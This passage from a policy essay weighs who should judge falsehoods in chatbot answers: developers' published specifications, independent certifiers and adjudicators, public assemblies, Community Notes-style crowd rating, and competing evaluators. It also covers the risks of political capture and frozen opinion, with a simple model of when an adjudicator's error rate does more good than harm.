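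A government can demand evidence that a company would never volunteer, take its time investigating, and make its decisions binding. But people often ask chatbots about the government, and officials would have an interest in how claims about unemployment, war deaths or election results were judged. A government would be more credible judging whether a hat blocks ultraviolet light than whether its own programme to distribute hats had worked. The Indian fact-checking unit that the Bombay High Court struck down had this conflict of interest.

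In practice, developers make most of the decisions about what counts as false. They choose the training data, write instructions for contested topics and decide which errors to fix. Some also publish specifications for how their models should behave, as Anthropic has done for Claude. Outsiders can then compare a model's answers with its specification. If the specification requires balanced answers on minimum wages and the model presents only the studies that found job losses, a critic can show that the model broke the rule without settling whether minimum wages reduce employment.

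The July 2025 order partly relies on this approach, since vendors can satisfy its neutrality principle by disclosing a model's instructions or specifications. But developers decide how demanding their specifications are. They can leave out any promise about accuracy, and if they make one, they are usually the first to judge whether they have kept it. This arrangement works best when someone else can check the promise, as with Workado's claim of 98% accuracy.

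### Certifiers and adjudicators

Evans and colleagues suggest that specialised bodies, separate from the developer, could handle certification and adjudication. Large technology companies could set up these bodies to regulate themselves, a government could create them by law, or the arrangement could fall somewhere in between.

Certifying and adjudicating expose a body to different pressures. A certifier that developers pay may be reluctant to fail a large customer. Before the 2008 financial crisis, credit rating agencies gave high grades to many bad mortgage investments, and the banks that issued those investments paid for the ratings. Paying certifiers from a levy on all developers, and having a regulator assign them, would weaken the incentive to please customers. An adjudicator faces pressure from whoever cares about the answer, such as a politician, a company or an angry public. Long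 fixed terms and an independent budget would help, as they do for judges.

Separating adjudication from certification also limits what either body can do alone. A captured adjudicator could rule that a true claim was false, but a certifier that had tested the system on thousands of other claims would not have to withdraw the system's certificate. If one agency did both jobs, a single appointment could compromise both the rulings and the certificates.

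### Letting the public decide

Wachter and colleagues want providers to align their models with truth through "open, democratic processes", instead of relying on the crude consensus that models learn from whatever people have written most often.

Something similar has been tried at least once. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project asked about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on principles for a chatbot, then trained a model on the result. How a model should behave is a sensible thing to put to a vote. A public assembly could also decide how to treat claims without enough evidence, a choice that more than tripled the reported rate of falsehood in JSFactCheckBench. It could set the threshold for negligence, or decide how many half-truths are as bad as one flat falsehood. These choices depend on what people value, and engineers have no special authority over them.

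The assembly would have no such standing to decide the year of the Fair Labor Standards Act. If 60% of its members voted for 1936, they would be wrong. Wachter and colleagues don't propose votes of this kind, but a provider that consulted the public on a contentious topic might be tempted to treat the most popular answer as true. That would reproduce the consensus problem that Wachter and colleagues set out to solve.

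### Agreement between people who usually disagree

Community Notes, on the social network X, is the largest working attempt to have a crowd correct falsehoods. Volunteers write notes on misleading posts, and other volunteers rate whether the notes are helpful. X displays a note only if it wins support from people who have tended to disagree in their past ratings. A simplified version of the calculation is

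predicted rating = h + v × f,

where v is the rater's viewpoint, f is how strongly the note appeals to one side, and h is how helpful the note is after allowing for that appeal. X doesn't ask about anyone's politics. It infers viewpoints from patterns in the ratings.

Suppose that the two sides have viewpoints of +1 and −1. Ninety people from the first side rate a note helpful (1), and ten from the other rate it unhelpful (0). A simple vote gives the note 90%. In the formula, h + f = 1 for the first side and h − f = 0 for the other, so h is only 0.5. If 80% of each side rated another note helpful, f would be 0 and h would be 0.8. The formula would therefore rank the second note higher, although it would get only 80% in a simple vote.

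The notes that X displays seem to be quite accurate. Researchers at the University of California San Diego checked 205 notes about Covid vaccines and reported in JAMA in 2024 that 97.5% were entirely accurate. A bigger problem is that notes appear late. Isaac Slaughter and colleagues (2025), at the University of Washington, estimated that reposts fell by 46% once a note appeared, but by only about 12% over a post's whole life. These figures imply that only about a quarter of the reposts expected without a note would have come after the note appeared. The Digital Democracy Institute of the Americas found in 2025 that more than 90% of submitted notes never reached the public.

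A post without a note isn't necessarily true. A false claim that one side badly wants to believe may never get a note, because that side won't rate a correction as helpful. Requiring agreement from both sides keeps either one from taking control of the system, but it leaves some of the most divisive falsehoods uncorrected.

Chatbot answers are usually private, so nobody else sees a wrong answer in time to write a note, and the user may act on it within minutes. A company could publish a sample of answers, with its users' consent, and ask a crowd to rate them. That might be a good way to audit answers about politics, but it would not warn the person who received a wrong answer.

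### Several evaluators

Users could instead choose among competing evaluators. On the social network Bluesky, people can already subscribe to independent services that label posts. A chatbot could let a user pick a medical association's filter for health and a newspaper's for politics. If one evaluator started to protect a politician, its users could switch to another.

Users might also leave an honest evaluator for one that flattered their opinions. It would help to publish evaluators' scores on forecasts whose outcomes are now known and on test claims with planted errors, so that users could at least see which evaluators were usually right. The scores would be less useful for judging claims about disputed causes, where no outcome settles the matter.

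Offering a choice of evaluators also can't settle whether a penalty is due. If one evaluator calls an accusation false and another calls it unproven, a court still needs a single verdict before it can order compensation. Competing evaluators are therefore better suited to advising users than to judging complaints.

### Capture and frozen opinion

Evans and colleagues see a serious danger that political interests will capture whatever body decides what is true and use it for propaganda or censorship. This would probably be worse for chatbots than for newspapers. If one newspaper is ordered not to print a story, others can still print it, and the editor can complain in public. A change to a widely used chatbot filter could remove a claim from millions of private conversations on the same day. Users would not see what was missing, and a critic would struggle to show that the chatbot would otherwise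 have said it.

An agency that judges what is false can come under political control even if its first rulings are accurate. It might start by correcting dates and drug doses, which hardly anyone would oppose. A new minister could then change the list of approved sources or appoint different specialists without amending the law, and every filter trained to predict the agency's verdicts would then reflect those changes.

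Opinion can also become fixed without anyone intending it. In March 2020 the World Health Organization announced on Twitter, as a fact, that Covid was not airborne. It later accepted that the virus spreads through the air. A filter that treated the organisation's word as final would have blocked the correct claim while people were deciding whether to open windows. If chatbots using that filter had also helped to write later articles, reviews and lessons, those texts would have repeated the filter's verdict and seemed to confirm it independently.

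Evans and colleagues think the first standards could last for decades, as constitutions do. They therefore want standards that target egregious falsehoods without forcing AI systems to conform, encourage those systems to propose alternative theories, avoid binding adjudicators strongly to precedent, and keep rules for AI from spreading to human speech. They also want verdicts to be provisional and, at least in some cases, the reasons for them to be published.

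These safeguards would have helped with the airborne claim. Published reasons would have let aerosol specialists challenge the weak step in the argument. An appeal would have let them take their case to someone other than the World Health Organization. A provisional verdict could have changed within weeks, and in the meantime a chatbot could have told users that some scientists suspected airborne spread and that the organisation disagreed.

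These safeguards work less well against deliberate capture. A government that controls the adjudicator can publish bad reasons for its rulings, and if it also controls the appeal, nobody has to answer objections. Allowing caveated dissent would still let users learn that another view exists, but a captured adjudicator could declare even the most cautious dissent too confident. The safeguards need institutions that the government can't easily replace, such as independent courts, and these are least common in the countries most likely to abuse a falsehood standard.

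### The victims of unjudged falsehoods

Refusing to judge falsehoods also hurts people. In Iran in 2020, hundreds of people died of methanol poisoning after a rumour spread that drinking alcohol would cure Covid. A filter that relied on the World Health Organization would have blocked that claim, but also the correct claim that Covid was airborne. A rule that let AI systems disagree with the WHO if they added a caveat would have allowed both. It would be better to also require stronger evidence for more dangerous claims, since advice to open a window needs less support than advice to drink alcohol as a cure.

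The Norwegian father could not have stopped a neighbour from asking ChatGPT about him, and he might never have known that anyone had. He had not used a product carelessly or ignored a warning. A patient whose doctor relies on a false summary is in a similar position. People with money and lawyers can sometimes sue, but leaving falsehood to private lawsuits mostly protects those who find out about it and can afford to act.

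A chatbot's falsehoods can also harm people who aren't deceived. Evans and colleagues point out that if users can't tell a chatbot's true statements from its false ones, they can only protect themselves from the false ones by disbelieving both. A worried parent who rightly distrusts chatbots may then ignore correct advice to go to hospital.

When no public body judges what is false, the developer still chooses what the model learns and which complaints to act on, usually without publishing its reasons or allowing appeals. Anyone who fears an unaccountable arbiter of truth has reason to worry about this too.

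How much a judge's mistakes matter depends on how often they occur and how bad it is to suppress a truth. Suppose that people challenge 1,000 claims, of which half are false. Without a judge, all 500 falsehoods remain. A judge who errs 5% of the time leaves 25 falsehoods and wrongly blocks 25 truths. If blocking a truth is w times as bad as leaving a falsehood, the judge does less harm as long as

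25 + 25w < 500,

which means that w is below 19. With an error rate of 30%, the judge leaves 150 falsehoods and blocks 150 truths, and w has to be below about 2.3.

A careful adjudicator might well have an error rate of 5% on birth dates, criminal records and the contents of product data sheets. On disputed economics or the government's own performance, the rate may be higher than 30%, and a captured adjudicator's errors would all favour the same side. A binding judge is therefore most useful for the first group of claims, which also involves many of the identifiable victims, while capture is most dangerous in the second. A legislature could give an independent adjudicator power over the first group and leave the second to competing evaluators, crowds and caveats. The Norwegian father could then obtain an order against the story about his children, but no official would rule on whether a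 chatbot had been fair about the minister's economic record.
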